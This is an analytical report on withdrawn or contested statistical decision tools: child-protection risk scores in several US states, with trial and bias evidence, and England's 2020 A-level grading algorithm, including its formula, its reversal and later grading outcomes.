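The Illinois system, Rapid Safety Feedback, came from the non-profit Eckerd Connects and its for-profit partner Mindshare Technology. After an allegation reached the state hotline, the software rated the child's risk of harm over the next two years (Route Fifty, *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children*, 2017). In December 2017 Beverly Walker, who ran the state's Department of Children and Family Services, ended the $366,000 programme. She told the Chicago Tribune that it "didn't seem to be predicting much".

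According to the technology site Gizmodo, the newspaper had found that the software estimated that 4,100 children had a 90% chance of death or serious injury, and 369 had a 100% chance. But the software had not flagged Semaj Crosby or Itachi Boyle, who both died before the age of two after several allegations of abuse.

Eckerd Connects replied that 4,100 was less than 3% of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed in two years. This addresses the complaint that the software flagged too many children, but not the complaint that its probabilities were wrong. If 4,100 children had faced a 90% risk, about 3,700 of them would have died or suffered serious injury within two years. A score can rank children usefully even if its percentages are badly wrong, so the inflated figures do not prove that the ranking was worthless. The two missed deaths do not prove this either, since the staff who handled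 those allegations had not prevented the deaths.

Even an accurate ranking would have achieved little, because the department did not act on it. The Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *OIG Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes private agencies whose contracts required them to accept every family the department sent, including some with a supposed 99% chance of a child's death or serious injury. These families received no extra help. The vendor later admitted that the way it worded the probabilities was "confusing".

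After the withdrawal, Illinois workers made their decisions without a score. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the department planned to improve how it indexed and linked its investigations, and was considering asking for a change in the law so that it could keep records of unproven allegations. Both measures would give workers more of the family history that a risk score summarises. Nobody seems to have checked whether workers then missed fewer children.

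### Oregon: a checklist in place of a score

Oregon's Safety at Screening Tool, in use from 2018, followed the Allegheny design but added a statistical correction, which the Oregon Department of Human Services intended to offset racial bias in the past decisions the model had learned from. In May 2022 the department announced that it would stop using the tool. Senator Ron Wyden, who had raised concerns about racial bias, welcomed the decision and said child protection decisions were too important for "untested algorithms" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2022).

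The department's spokesman told Willamette Week (2022) that press coverage of algorithmic bias had nothing to do with the decision. He said the department had chosen in 2021 to replace its screening process and the score did not fit the new one. Rittenhouse and colleagues instead attribute the withdrawal to concerns about Black families. The two explanations are hard to separate because equity was one of the department's stated aims for the new process.

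The new process, Structured Decision Making, is a checklist of set questions about the reported family, so Oregon did not return to unaided judgment. Workers can trace the checklist's answer more easily than a score drawn from hundreds of records. But Wyden's objection also applied to the checklist unless Oregon tested it against the score it had dropped, and no such test appears to be public.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

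Grimon and Mills ran their trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers there meet each weekday morning and decide together which reports to investigate. The tool gave them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. Its developers trained it on about 500,000 past records, mostly of families' earlier contact with child protection, and it does not use information about the new allegation. Given one child who later entered foster care and one who did not, it ranks the first child higher about 76% of the time.

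Grimon and Mills randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to two groups. The teams could see scores for only one group and were free to ignore them. Households stayed in the same group if somebody reported them again. To measure harm, the researchers used statewide hospital records, which do not depend on what the child protection agency chose to investigate.

Children whose scores were available to the teams did better. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child. The share of children in the worst 1% of the harm index fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%. The teams investigated about 30% of reports in both groups, so the improvement came from choosing different families to investigate.

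These results are encouraging but not overwhelming. The fall in injuries just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the index that combines them or the test on the worst 1%. They found no significant change in new reports or in removals from home. The trial is part of a research programme led by two of the Allegheny tool's developers, one of whom also led the development of the Colorado tool. It is still stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because it randomized which families had a visible score.

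The teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. They seem to have improved by using the score to summarize the family's past and focusing on the present. Their notes mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often when a score was available. The benefits were almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the teams had the score, compared with 6% when they didn't. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any number on the screen would have prompted the teams to think about family history.

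*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) reports similar findings from verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to history and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision to match it. They did not object in principle to using an algorithm. Wildeman concludes that such tools may have only a modest effect, which is a reason for caution about expectations based on a single trial.

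### When the score was wrong

For a time after August 2016, a fault in Allegheny's tool made it display some incorrect scores. Database queries returned zeros where a family had a record, so a parent with several earlier reports could appear to have none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that screeners should have seen and compared them with what the screeners did.

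Screeners' decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the ones displayed to them. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60% of the cases where the correct score was higher, but in only about 30% of the others. After investigating, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

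Screeners were less good at spotting false alarms. They investigated 66% of all cases in which the screen displayed the high-risk notice, and 57% of those in which the notice was a mistake. Below the top scores, there was little sign that they discounted scores that were too high. Most of the errors were small, so the fault did not test the screeners severely.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners did well partly because they could still open the underlying records, which were correct, and because they had learned the job before the score existed. Screeners who have always worked with a score may be less able to notice a wrong one. Likewise, an agency that drops a score after ten years may hand the decisions to people who have never made them without it.

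### Racial gaps with and without the score

About half of Allegheny's reports involve a Black child, though Black people are 13.5% of the population. This makes the county a better place than Colorado to study race, because only 170 children in the Colorado trial were Black. In that trial, Black children with low scores were far more likely than other low-scoring children to be investigated when teams couldn't see the scores, and about equally likely when they could. Some groups in that comparison had as few as 23 children. Differences in harm between disadvantaged children and others also appeared to shrink, but the change was not statistically significant. An earlier draft reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to a software error.

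Two teams have measured the racial gap in Allegheny. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and others compared the screeners' decisions with a simulation in which the score alone decided. After they published, the county sent them a corrected dataset, and they repeated the analysis as Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The new figures, for reports where staff had a choice, are:

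| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the score | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Score alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The score alone would have produced a much wider gap than the workers did. More children would also be investigated in the simulation, 58% compared with fewer than half, which may account for some of the difference. In the original analysis, the score alone was right more often than workers who used it, by 51.0% to 46.5%, but in the corrected analysis it was right slightly less often, by 48.4% to 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues now say they cannot tell which is more accurate.

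Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 79,725 reports made between 2010 and 2019, before and after the tool was introduced. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. Among the highest-scoring reports, it reduced the gap by 6 points, or 65%, probably because the high-risk notice makes investigation the default and gives screeners less discretion to treat similar families differently.

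Rittenhouse and colleagues found a larger reduction than the 0.7 points in the table. They counted reports rather than children and covered more years before and after the change. Their yearly figures also suggest that the overall gap widened again after the first drop, although the improvement among high-scoring reports lasted.

Fairness improved without a loss of accuracy. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a false negative when staff screened out a report and a child went into foster care within six months. False negatives fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of reports involving white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% of those involving Black children. False positives, meaning investigations that confirmed no allegation, fell by 18% for both groups. They rose over the same period for abuse reports, which the county must always investigate, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the fall. Two of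 the three researchers disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county.

### Why the findings are compatible

The Allegheny algorithm's score is more biased on its own than the decisions of workers who use it. Those workers' decisions are in turn less biased than the decisions of workers without the score. Workers without the score hear the allegation but may not have time to read a long family history. The score summarises that history but can't take account of the call. Workers with the score have both kinds of information, and they can disregard a score that doesn't fit.

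No agency in these studies made decisions by the score alone, and Colorado law would not have allowed it. Grimon and Mills therefore simulated a rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the rule, children would have fared no better than they did with teams that used the score as advice. The rule would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children.

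For an agency considering dropping an advisory score, the relevant comparison is between workers with the score and workers without it. The evidence from Allegheny and Colorado modestly favours keeping the score. It applies much less to Illinois, where the software came from a different maker and was said to predict death and serious injury. Oregon's tool was closer to Allegheny's, but neither the Allegheny nor the Colorado study compared a score with a structured checklist.

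### Does the score predict harm or contact with the system?

Critics object that the Allegheny score predicts removal from home, which is a decision officials make. As with crime forecasts trained on police records, a model trained on removals may give higher scores to poor or Black families if the agency already watches them more closely. It can do this without using race, because past reports and arrests carry much of the same information. Michigan research cited by Rittenhouse and colleagues makes the objection more plausible. Calls about Black children there were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

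The county's data also cover some families better than others. The tool's first version used public welfare and behavioural health records. A parent who relies on public services appears in those records, but one who pays a private clinic for drug treatment may not. That version also predicted whether somebody would report the child again, an outcome even further from actual harm than removal. Later versions predict only removal.

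The critics' main document is *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union with researchers from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). It argues that technical choices, such as what to predict, can amount to policy decisions. HRDAG (2023) quotes the audit team's complaint that some of the predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families, who have no way to challenge them. HRDAG also reports that the US Justice Department was concerned that the tool might be permanently flagging parents with disabilities.

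Colorado hospital data, which the tool's developers did not have when they built it, are the best evidence that the score predicts something about children's safety as well as the agency's behaviour. Among children whose scores the teams couldn't see, those with higher scores went on to have more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. The pattern was similar across racial, ethnic and income groups and for both sexes. Children with the top score whom the teams had chosen not to investigate did especially badly, at almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average for harm.

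That does not fully answer the critics. Allegheny's model uses jail and court records that Colorado's mostly lacks, so its link to harm could be weaker or stronger than Colorado's. Hospital visits also reflect poverty as well as maltreatment. A child with asthma in damp housing may need emergency care even if the parents are attentive. An investigation would not necessarily help a family with a high risk of harm, either. The Colorado teams seem to have understood this, since they did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores.

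The complaint about permanent suspicion applies to the records as well as the score. Allegheny's screeners could read the same histories before 2016, and Illinois considered keeping more of those records after it dropped its software.

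## The exam algorithm of August 2020

In England in the summer of 2020, an algorithm determined most A-level grades, whereas the child protection scores in Allegheny and Colorado were only advice to workers. The government withdrew the algorithm four days after students got their results. A levels are exams students in England take at about 18. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail, and universities make offers that depend on them, so a student can lose a place if one grade is too low.

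Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, cancelled the summer exams on 18 March because of the pandemic. Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, had advised him to hold them with students sitting apart. According to FE Week's *Ofqual and the exams fiasco*, the regulator's second choice was to delay them, and its third was to use calculated grades. Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual, suggested that these take the form of a teacher's certificate and not imitate exam grades.

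Williamson chose calculated grades. On 31 March he directed Ofqual to base them on schools' judgments, standardise them across schools and, as far as possible, keep the distribution of grades similar to earlier years. The Department for Education explained in a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that it feared a jump in grades would be unfair to students from other years competing for the same places and jobs. It also knew from the start that calculated grades could never be completely fair to everybody. At that stage, officials worried less about a statistical model than about teachers' predictions, which they thought might be unfair to disadvantaged students and some ethnic minorities.

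### What the schools sent in

For every student in every subject, schools submitted a centre assessment grade, which was the grade teachers thought the student would most probably have got in the exam. They also submitted a rank order of all the students taking each subject at the school. At least two members of staff, including the head of department, had to approve these judgments, and schools were not supposed to reveal them to students or parents.

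Ofqual's technical report on the method, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), explains that teachers were asked to rank students because people compare two students more reliably than they compare one student with an abstract standard. In earlier studies, teachers' estimates had correlated fairly strongly with actual grades, at 0.76 to 0.85, though they tended to be too high. Ofqual therefore planned to rely on teachers' rankings and use statistics to set how many of each grade a school received. For most students, the grade their teachers had estimated was not used.

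When Ofqual consulted the public on this plan, 89% of respondents supported the aims of standardisation, but only 54% agreed that statistics should carry more weight than teachers' grades. Taylor later said that all the teaching unions had supported the approach, but the department told the inquiry that only 45% of the unions and teacher groups that responded had agreed with the aims.

### From a school's past results to a student's grade

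Ofqual called its method the Direct Centre Performance model. For each subject at each school, it worked as follows:

1. Take the school's A-level results in the subject over the previous three years, and work out the share of students who got each grade or a higher one.
2. Divide past A-level students nationally into ten bands by their average result at GCSE, the exams taken at 16. For each band, work out the share who got each grade or higher in the subject. In Ofqual's example, 36.1% of the top band got an A*, compared with 0.5% of the fifth.
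3. Use those national shares to forecast the results of the school's past students from their GCSEs.
4. Make the same forecast for this year's students.
5. Raise or lower the school's past results by the difference between the two forecasts.
6. Hand out the resulting grades in the teachers' rank order, starting at the top.

The fifth step is a formula, which the exam boards calculated separately for each grade:

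P = c + r × (q − p)

- **P** is the share of this year's students at the school who should get that grade or higher.
- **c** is the share of its past students who did.
- **p** is the share of its past students who would have done so if they had matched students nationally with similar GCSEs.
- **q** is the same forecast for this year's students.
- **r** is the proportion of students with a usable GCSE record, among the past students or this year's, whichever is lower. If few students have records, the correction shrinks towards zero.

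The formula used only the difference between the forecasts, so a school that usually beat the national pattern kept its advantage. But a student's GCSE results shifted the whole school's grade distribution rather than setting that student's own grade, so one student's bad results, perhaps because of illness, could lower a classmate's grade.

The method also ignored whether a school was improving. Ofqual had considered this and found that past trends were a poor guide. In 2015 and 2016, only 0.8% of schools had GCSE results that rose by more than the national average change in both years. That is a good reason not to forecast improvement in general, but it did not help students at schools that had improved.

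### An invented class of 20

Suppose 20 students at a school are due to take A-level history, and 60 took it there in the previous three years. None of the 60 got an A*. Three got an A, 12 a B, 21 a C, 15 a D and six an E, and three failed. This year's class has slightly better GCSE results than they had. Usable GCSE records exist for 57 of the 60 past students (95%) and 18 of the 20 current ones (90%), so r is 0.9.

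| Grade or higher | Past results (c) | Forecast for past students (p) | Forecast for this year (q) | Share allowed (P) | Ranks that get the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 1% | 2% | 0.9% | None |
| A | 5% | 7% | 10% | 7.7% | 1–2 |
| B | 25% | 25% | 30% | 29.5% | 3–6 |
| C | 60% | 55% | 60% | 64.5% | 7–13 |
| D | 85% | 83% | 86% | 87.7% | 14–18 |
| E | 95% | 96% | 97% | 95.9% | 19 |
| U | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20 |

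For grade B, P is 25 + 0.9 × (30 − 25) = 29.5%. To turn the shares into grades, the boards subtracted 0.5 from each student's rank and divided by the class size. The student then got the highest grade whose share was at least that large. For the top student, this is (1 − 0.5) ÷ 20 = 2.5%, which is more than the 0.9% share for an A* but within the 7.7% share for an A.

So the best student in the class gets an A, whatever the teachers think. For the student to get an A*, the school's share of A*s would have to be at least 2.5%. Nobody at the school has had an A* in three years, so that whole share would have to come from the GCSE correction. The student's own work counts only towards first place in the ranking. At a school where 10% of history students usually get an A*, and where this year's GCSE results are no different from before, the top two students in a class of 20 would both get one.

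The same calculation hurts the student in last place, who is at 97.5%. Only 95.9% of students can get an E or higher, because three students failed in earlier years, so this student fails even if the teachers expected a D.

Next, the boards converted each student's position into a mark, with 500 as the provisional boundary for an A and 600 for an A*. They then moved the boundaries nationally so that the overall results in the subject came close to the forecast. In the invented class, the top student would have about 576 marks and the second about 503. The second student would lose the A if the A boundary rose slightly, while the top student would get an A* only if the A* boundary fell by 24 marks.

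### Small classes

Past results are a poor guide when there are only a few of them, so Ofqual treated small classes differently. It used a type of average of the number of students this year (n) and the number over the past years (m):

N = 1 ÷ (0.5/n + 0.5/m)

If N was below 5, students got their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, the boards blended the two distributions, giving the teachers' grades a weight of (15 − N) ÷ 10. Above 15, as in the invented history class, where N is 30, the boards used only the statistics. A class of six with 24 past students has an N of 9.6, so its teachers' grades count for 54%. A class of three with nine past students has an N of 4.5, so its students get their teachers' grades. Students also got their teachers' grades at any school that had no past results in the subject.

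Since teachers' grades were generous on average, students in small classes did better. Ofqual could have lowered everyone else's grades to keep the national total level, but it decided this would be unfair to students in larger classes and let the total rise. The effect varied widely by subject. In music, where 69% of schools had a small class, the share of students with an A or A* was 17.5 percentage points above the statistical forecast. In German, it was 15.8 points above. In mathematics, where 9% of schools had a small class, the difference was 0.4 points.

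### Whose grades fell

There were 718,276 A-level entries in England. The algorithm's grade was lower than the teachers' grade for 39.1% of them, the same for 58.7% and higher for 2.2%. Most reductions were by one grade, but 3.3% of entries dropped by two grades and 0.2% by three or more.

Those figures count entries. Most students take three A levels, so the share of students marked down was higher. Although the algorithm left most entries unchanged, Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) shows that 184,406 of the 274,566 students (67%) had at least one grade below their teachers' grade.

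Even after the algorithm lowered teachers' grades, national results were better than in 2019, with the share of A and A* grades up by 2.4 percentage points. This was possible because the teachers' grades were much higher than any previous year's results. A reduction does not show that the algorithm's grade was wrong, since nobody knows what the student would have got in the exam.

Much of the criticism concerned private schools. The table gives figures for these schools and for the largest groups of state schools and colleges. Academies are state schools that operate independently of local councils.

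| Type of school | Entries lowered | Entries in classes too small to standardise | A or A* in 2019 | A or A* from the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private schools | 33.8% | 8.3% | 43.3% | 48.7% |
| Academies | 39.7% | 4.4% | 23.1% | 25.4% |
| Comprehensive and middle schools | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.5% | 22.1% |
| Further education colleges | 45.6% | 5.9% | 12.3% | 13.7% |
| Sixth-form colleges | 39.8% | 0.6% | 21.9% | 22.0% |

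The share of top grades rose by the most percentage points at private schools, partly because of their small classes. But private schools started from a much higher level, and relative to 2019 their share rose by roughly an eighth, about as much as at comprehensives and further education colleges. Sixth-form colleges, which teach large numbers of students aged 16 to 18 and had almost no small classes, lost out most clearly. Their results hardly changed while nearly everyone else's went up. Small classes do not explain the whole pattern, since further education colleges had more of them than academies and still had the most entries lowered. How generously each school's teachers had graded also mattered.

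### The tests before results day

Ofqual had compared several methods by testing how well each predicted the actual 2019 grades. It chose the most accurate one that did not systematically favour any group. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the method's predictions were within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of students, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries in the subject. The same was true of 12 of 22 subjects at GCSE, which has more grades and for which Ofqual had less past data. English and mathematics reached 99%.

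Exact matches were less common. Ofqual judged the rates broadly comparable to the chance that an ordinary examiner's marking gives a student the same grade as the senior examiner's.

That comparison was too favourable to the algorithm, because the test assumed that schools had ranked their students correctly. It measured errors in how many of each grade a school received, but not errors in which students received them. Teachers' rankings are good but imperfect, so accuracy in August 2020 must have been lower than in the test. "Within one grade" is also a loose standard for students whose university offers depend on exact grades.

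The test also lacked a baseline, because Ofqual could not check teachers' grades in the same way. Teachers had never before produced grades for this purpose. Ofqual had evidence about the grades teachers predict for university applications, but teachers make those predictions earlier and with less information.

Checks for unfairness between groups found that a school's make-up by sex, ethnicity, poverty or special needs had only a small effect on the accuracy of its predicted results. The algorithm's main fault did not show up in these averages, because it affected individuals who were unlike their school's previous students. Ofqual (2020) told MPs that it had worried about bright students at schools with a history of low results, and estimated that this problem affected about 0.2% of grades. It could not determine in advance which of those grades deserved to change, so it relied on appeals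 to settle them afterwards. Human judgment would therefore have entered only after a student had received the wrong grade.

### The warnings

The House of Commons Education Committee warned on 7 July that standardisation could be unfair to some schools, and asked Ofqual to publish the model immediately so that outsiders could examine it. Ofqual published no details until results day, as the committee's chair, Robert Halfon, pointed out.

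Jon Coles, who runs the schools trust United Learning, wrote to Williamson about the grading three days after the committee's report, according to the inquiry's catalogue entry for *Letter from Jon Coles (United Learning)* (2025). Coles told the inquiry in 2025 that he had warned of "serious unfairness" to hundreds of thousands of young people, because nobody could model the grades accurately. In his account, Williamson replied that he might be right but it was "too late now to do anything about it". The education magazine Tes reported that Williamson told the inquiry he did not remember saying this.

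By August the government was discussing the problem. Schools Week's *DfE knew scale of result downgrades before 2020 exams fiasco* describes emails, obtained by the press, in which a deputy director at the department asked Ofqual on 5 August for reassurance about "outliers", meaning strong students at weak schools. Two days later Ofqual sent the prime minister's office a paper on the risks to these students, to disadvantaged students and to schools that expected better results than before. But after the reversal, Williamson told journalists that the seriousness of the problem had become clear to him over the weekend after results day.

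### From 13 to 17 August

Scotland had already had a row over its own standardised grades, and its government withdrew them on 11 August, two days before the English results. Helen MacNamara, then a senior official at the Cabinet Office, later told the inquiry that she "could not believe" the same thing had happened in England a week later, according to EdCentral, a digest of education news.

English students got their A-level results on Thursday 13 August. Some had lost university places, and students, parents and schools were furious. Newspapers that usually print photographs of teenagers celebrating showed them in tears. Williamson at first refused to back down, and Schools Week's *How exams survived one of their biggest tests* quotes him as saying on the Saturday, "No U-turn, no change".

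The government's fallback was to let students appeal using their mock exams, the practice papers that schools set during the year. At 3pm that Saturday, Ofqual published rules for these appeals that Williamson's office had approved. By 8pm he had demanded that Ofqual take them down, over the objections of Taylor and the chief regulator, Sally Collier. Taylor told MPs that the situation was by then "out of control", Tes reported. On one day during the crisis, Ofqual's board met three times to discuss going back to the teachers' grades, according to minutes described in Tes' *Revealed* (2020).

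On Monday 17 August, Ofqual announced that each student would get the higher of the teachers' grade and the algorithm's grade. The rule applied to A level grades already issued and to the GCSE results due that Thursday. At A level, the teachers' grade became the final grade for 97.8% of entries. The algorithm's grade was used for the other 15,939 entries, where it was higher.

The new rule meant that nobody lost a grade through the withdrawal. It corrected grades that were too low but left those that were too high. *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (Ofqual, 2020) acknowledges that the appeals system Ofqual had considered essential for outliers never came into use. The change came too late for some students. Steven Proud, an economist at the University of Bristol, wrote for the Economics Observatory that popular courses might already have filled up and that some universities were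 offering students incentives to wait until 2021.

A week after the reversal, MacNamara (2020) wrote in the note *Exam results 2020* that the episode had damaged public confidence, particularly in the department and Ofqual.

### Whether another algorithm would have survived

Boris Johnson, the prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm", which suggests a malfunction. Taylor told MPs that the approach had worked exactly as Ofqual intended but had lost public confidence. He apologised and accepted some of the blame, but stressed that Williamson had decided to standardise grades. Halfon summed up Ofqual's position as "Not me, guv", according to the record of the House of Commons Education Committee.

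Taylor was right about the arithmetic. Ministers had asked for a national distribution close to that of earlier years, and teachers had submitted far higher grades. Any method that met the request would have lowered a great many of those grades, and a different formula could only have changed which students had their grades lowered.

Ofqual could have prevented some of the most extreme results. Proud points out that about 1,400 results were lowered by three or more grades, and that nobody checked whether they made sense. Limiting those reductions would have changed at most 0.2% of entries, too few to make much difference to the national total. It would not have prevented the roughly 256,000 reductions of one grade.

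Taylor also argued that a better algorithm would not have been significantly more acceptable to the public, because students would not accept a lower grade without a chance to earn a higher one. He cited the rest of the United Kingdom as evidence. All four nations had decided in March to moderate teachers' grades, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also withdrew similar models. Tes reported that another witness at the inquiry also doubted that the public would have accepted any standardised grades. Williamson complained of "groupthink" across the four nations.

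The four withdrawals are weaker evidence than they seem, because the nations had all adopted much the same approach and could see each other abandon it. None of them held the exams that summer, although holding them had been Ofqual's first choice.

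## Teachers' grades in place of the algorithm, 2020 to 2026

Teachers' grades replaced England's exam algorithm for only two summers. The government then brought exams back, and by 2023 Ofqual had returned to roughly the grading standard of 2019. Researchers have measured teachers' grades more closely than the human judgments that replaced withdrawn algorithms in the United States, partly because every student in 2020 had both a teacher's grade and an algorithm's grade. Because those students sat no exams, researchers can only compare the two grades with other evidence, such as a separate test or the students' later progress.

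### Top grades from 2019 to 2026

| Year | How students got their A level grades | Entries with an A or A* in England |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Exams | 25.2% |
| 2020 | The teachers' grade or the algorithm's, whichever was higher | 38.1% |
| 2021 | Teachers' assessment of the content they had taught | 44.3% |
| 2022 | Exams, with lenient grading | 35.9% |
| 2023 | Exams, close to the 2019 standard | 26.5% |
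| 2026 | Exams, same standard | 28.3% |

The 2020 share would have been 27.6% under the algorithm's grades, so withdrawing them added about 10.5 percentage points. The effect was greatest at the very top. According to Ofqual, 3,007 students taking three A levels got three A*s in 2019, and 7,754 did in 2020. The algorithm would have given 2,996 students that result.

In January 2021 the government cancelled exams again. School closures had affected some areas more than others, which threatened the fairness of any national exam, according to *A Level and University Access 2021* (2021). No algorithm adjusted the grades this time. Ofqual's *Summer 2021 student-level equalities analysis* explains that teachers graded students on what they had been taught, which could be less than the full syllabus, and that schools could decide how to assess it. The share of top grades rose by another six percentage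 points, which "may come as a surprise" after so much lost teaching, according to the Education Policy Institute's *EPI analysis A level results 2021* (2021).

Exams returned in 2022 with a package of support for students. Ofqual brought grades back down towards the old standard in two steps, a plan it called the glidepath. In *Beyond teacher assessed grades*, Tuckett, Perrott and colleagues (2026) describe the plan as a transition that the high pandemic grades had made necessary. The first step removed a little under half of the rise since 2019, and the second removed most of the rest.

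Both alternatives to the glidepath would have been hard to defend. An immediate return to the old standard would have cut the share of entries with one of the top two grades from 44% to about 26% in a single summer, for students who had also missed months of school. If the 2021 standard had stayed, nearly half of all entries would still have received one of those grades, and selective universities would have struggled to tell applicants apart. The glidepath spread the drop over two year groups. Students who took A levels in 2023 may have fared worst, because teachers had set their GCSE grades in 2021 and their A levels were then graded to the old standard.

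The 2026 share is still three points above the 2019 share. The figure for England, Wales and Northern Ireland together is 28.5%, according to JCQ (2026), which represents the exam boards. The rise since 2019 need not mean that grading has become more generous again. The Education Policy Institute (2026) notes that Ofqual has held standards constant in recent years, so changes should reflect the students and their choice of subjects. A level entries have also grown more slowly than the number of 18-year-olds, so the students who take them may be slightly more academic than before.

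Statistics remained part of grading after exams returned. Ninomiya explains in *Reshuffling University Access* that in a normal year, exam boards set grade boundaries so that students with given GCSE results have about the same chance of a given A level grade as similar students in earlier years. The 2020 algorithm relied on the same kind of national relationship between GCSE results and A level grades. But in an exam year, students' own papers determine where they stand, which gives them a chance they did not have in 2020 to earn a higher grade.

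### A check against an independent test

Ofqual had one outside measure of the 2020 students. The National Reference Test is a short test in English and mathematics that a sample of students take a few months before their GCSEs, and it doesn't count towards their grades. The 2020 sample took it before schools closed. Ofqual matched the students' test results to the algorithm's GCSE grades and then to their final grades, 94% of which were the teachers' grades.

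GCSE grades run from 9 down to 1. A 7 is roughly equal to the old A, and a 4 is the standard pass. Ofqual examined three boundaries in each subject. At the boundary between 7 and 6, a student's test and GCSE results match if both are at grade 7 or above, or both are at 6 or below.

| Subject and boundary | 2019 exams | Algorithm's grades, 2020 | Final grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 7/6 | 84.1% | 83.8% | 81.3% |
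| English, 5/4 | 73.7% | 74.8% | 73.4% |
| English, 4/3 | 76.0% | 77.0% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics, 7/6 | 89.1% | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| Mathematics, 5/4 | 84.1% | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| Mathematics, 4/3 | 87.1% | 87.8% | 87.6% |

The algorithm's grades agreed with the test slightly more often than the teachers' grades did at all six boundaries, but only the difference at the 7/6 boundary in English was statistically significant. The six comparisons involve many of the same students, so their consistent direction is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

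At that one significant boundary, between grades 6 and 7, the algorithm gave 89 of every 1,000 students a 7 or above when the test placed them lower, compared with 132 for the final grades. The algorithm gave 73 a 6 or below when the test placed them higher, compared with 55 for the final grades. If the test is right, the switch to teachers' grades meant that 18 fewer students per 1,000 were graded too low at this boundary, but 43 more were graded too high.

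This is the best direct comparison of the algorithm with its human replacement, but the test is a seriously limited measure of a student's ability. It is shorter than a GCSE, uses different questions and has no consequences for students, some of whom improve in the months before their exams. Even real exam grades agreed with it only 84% of the time at the 7/6 boundary in English. The algorithm's grades agreed with it about as often, which was the best result Ofqual could have expected.

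Simple agreement can also be high when a rule provides no information. About a fifth of GCSE entries at ordinary state schools get a 7 or above. If the share in English is similar, placing every student below a 7 would agree with the test about 80% of the time. An agreement rate of 81% is therefore less impressive than it seems, and a difference of 2.5 points is more meaningful.

The algorithm used the teachers' rank order, so within a school the two sets of grades mostly put students in the same order and differ in where the grade lines fall. Ofqual's check therefore tests whether teachers' judgment or statistics was the better way to decide how many high grades each school should get, rather than how a machine compares with a teacher's knowledge of a student. It provides some evidence that the statistics were better in English and almost none that they were better in mathematics.

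It does not cover A levels, where the scandal began, and English and mathematics were the GCSE subjects where the algorithm worked best. It would also barely reflect the strong students at weak schools, as was the case with Ofqual's tests before results day.

### Teachers' predictions compared with exams

There is better evidence on how teachers' predictions generally compare with exam results. In *Predictive validity of A-level grades and teacher-predicted grades* (2021), McManus, Woolf and colleagues studied 81,202 people who applied to British medical schools between 2010 and 2018. Teachers had predicted 48.8% of A-level grades correctly, 44.7% too high and 6.5% too low. For 12,600 students whose later results were available, exam grades predicted medical school performance significantly better than the teachers' predictions did.

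Those were predictions for university applications, not the later grades that teachers submitted in 2020. McManus and colleagues assumed that the two would behave similarly, which is reasonable but untested. They also compared teachers with exams, but exams were not available in August 2020, when the choice was between teachers' grades and the algorithm, both imperfect substitutes.

Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021), in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, looked for signs of how teachers had made their judgments. Teachers' grades were about half a grade higher on average than exam results in earlier years, and they followed students' earlier attainment slightly more closely than exam grades do. This closer link could be because teachers ignored exam-day luck, such as nerves or a lucky choice of questions, or because they relied too much on students' old results and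 missed recent changes. The study could not distinguish between these explanations because no student received both a teacher's grade and an exam grade.

### Who gained

Ofqual's figures by type of school can separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of withdrawing it. The table shows percentage-point changes in the share of A level entries graded A or A*.

| Type of school | Rise from 2019 with the algorithm's grades | Further rise after the withdrawal | Final share in 2020 |
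|---|---|---|---|
| Private schools | 5.4 | 11.7 | 60.4% |
| Comprehensive and middle schools | 2.7 | 10.5 | 32.7% |
| Academies | 2.3 | 10.5 | 35.9% |
| Further education colleges | 1.5 | 10.1 | 23.9% |
| Sixth-form colleges | 0.2 | 9.5 | 31.5% |

Private schools gained most at both stages, and sixth-form colleges gained least. The gap between them widened by about seven points, roughly five of which came from the algorithm, which had favoured small classes. Protesters had accused the algorithm of favouring private schools, but going back to teachers' grades widened the gap by the other two points.

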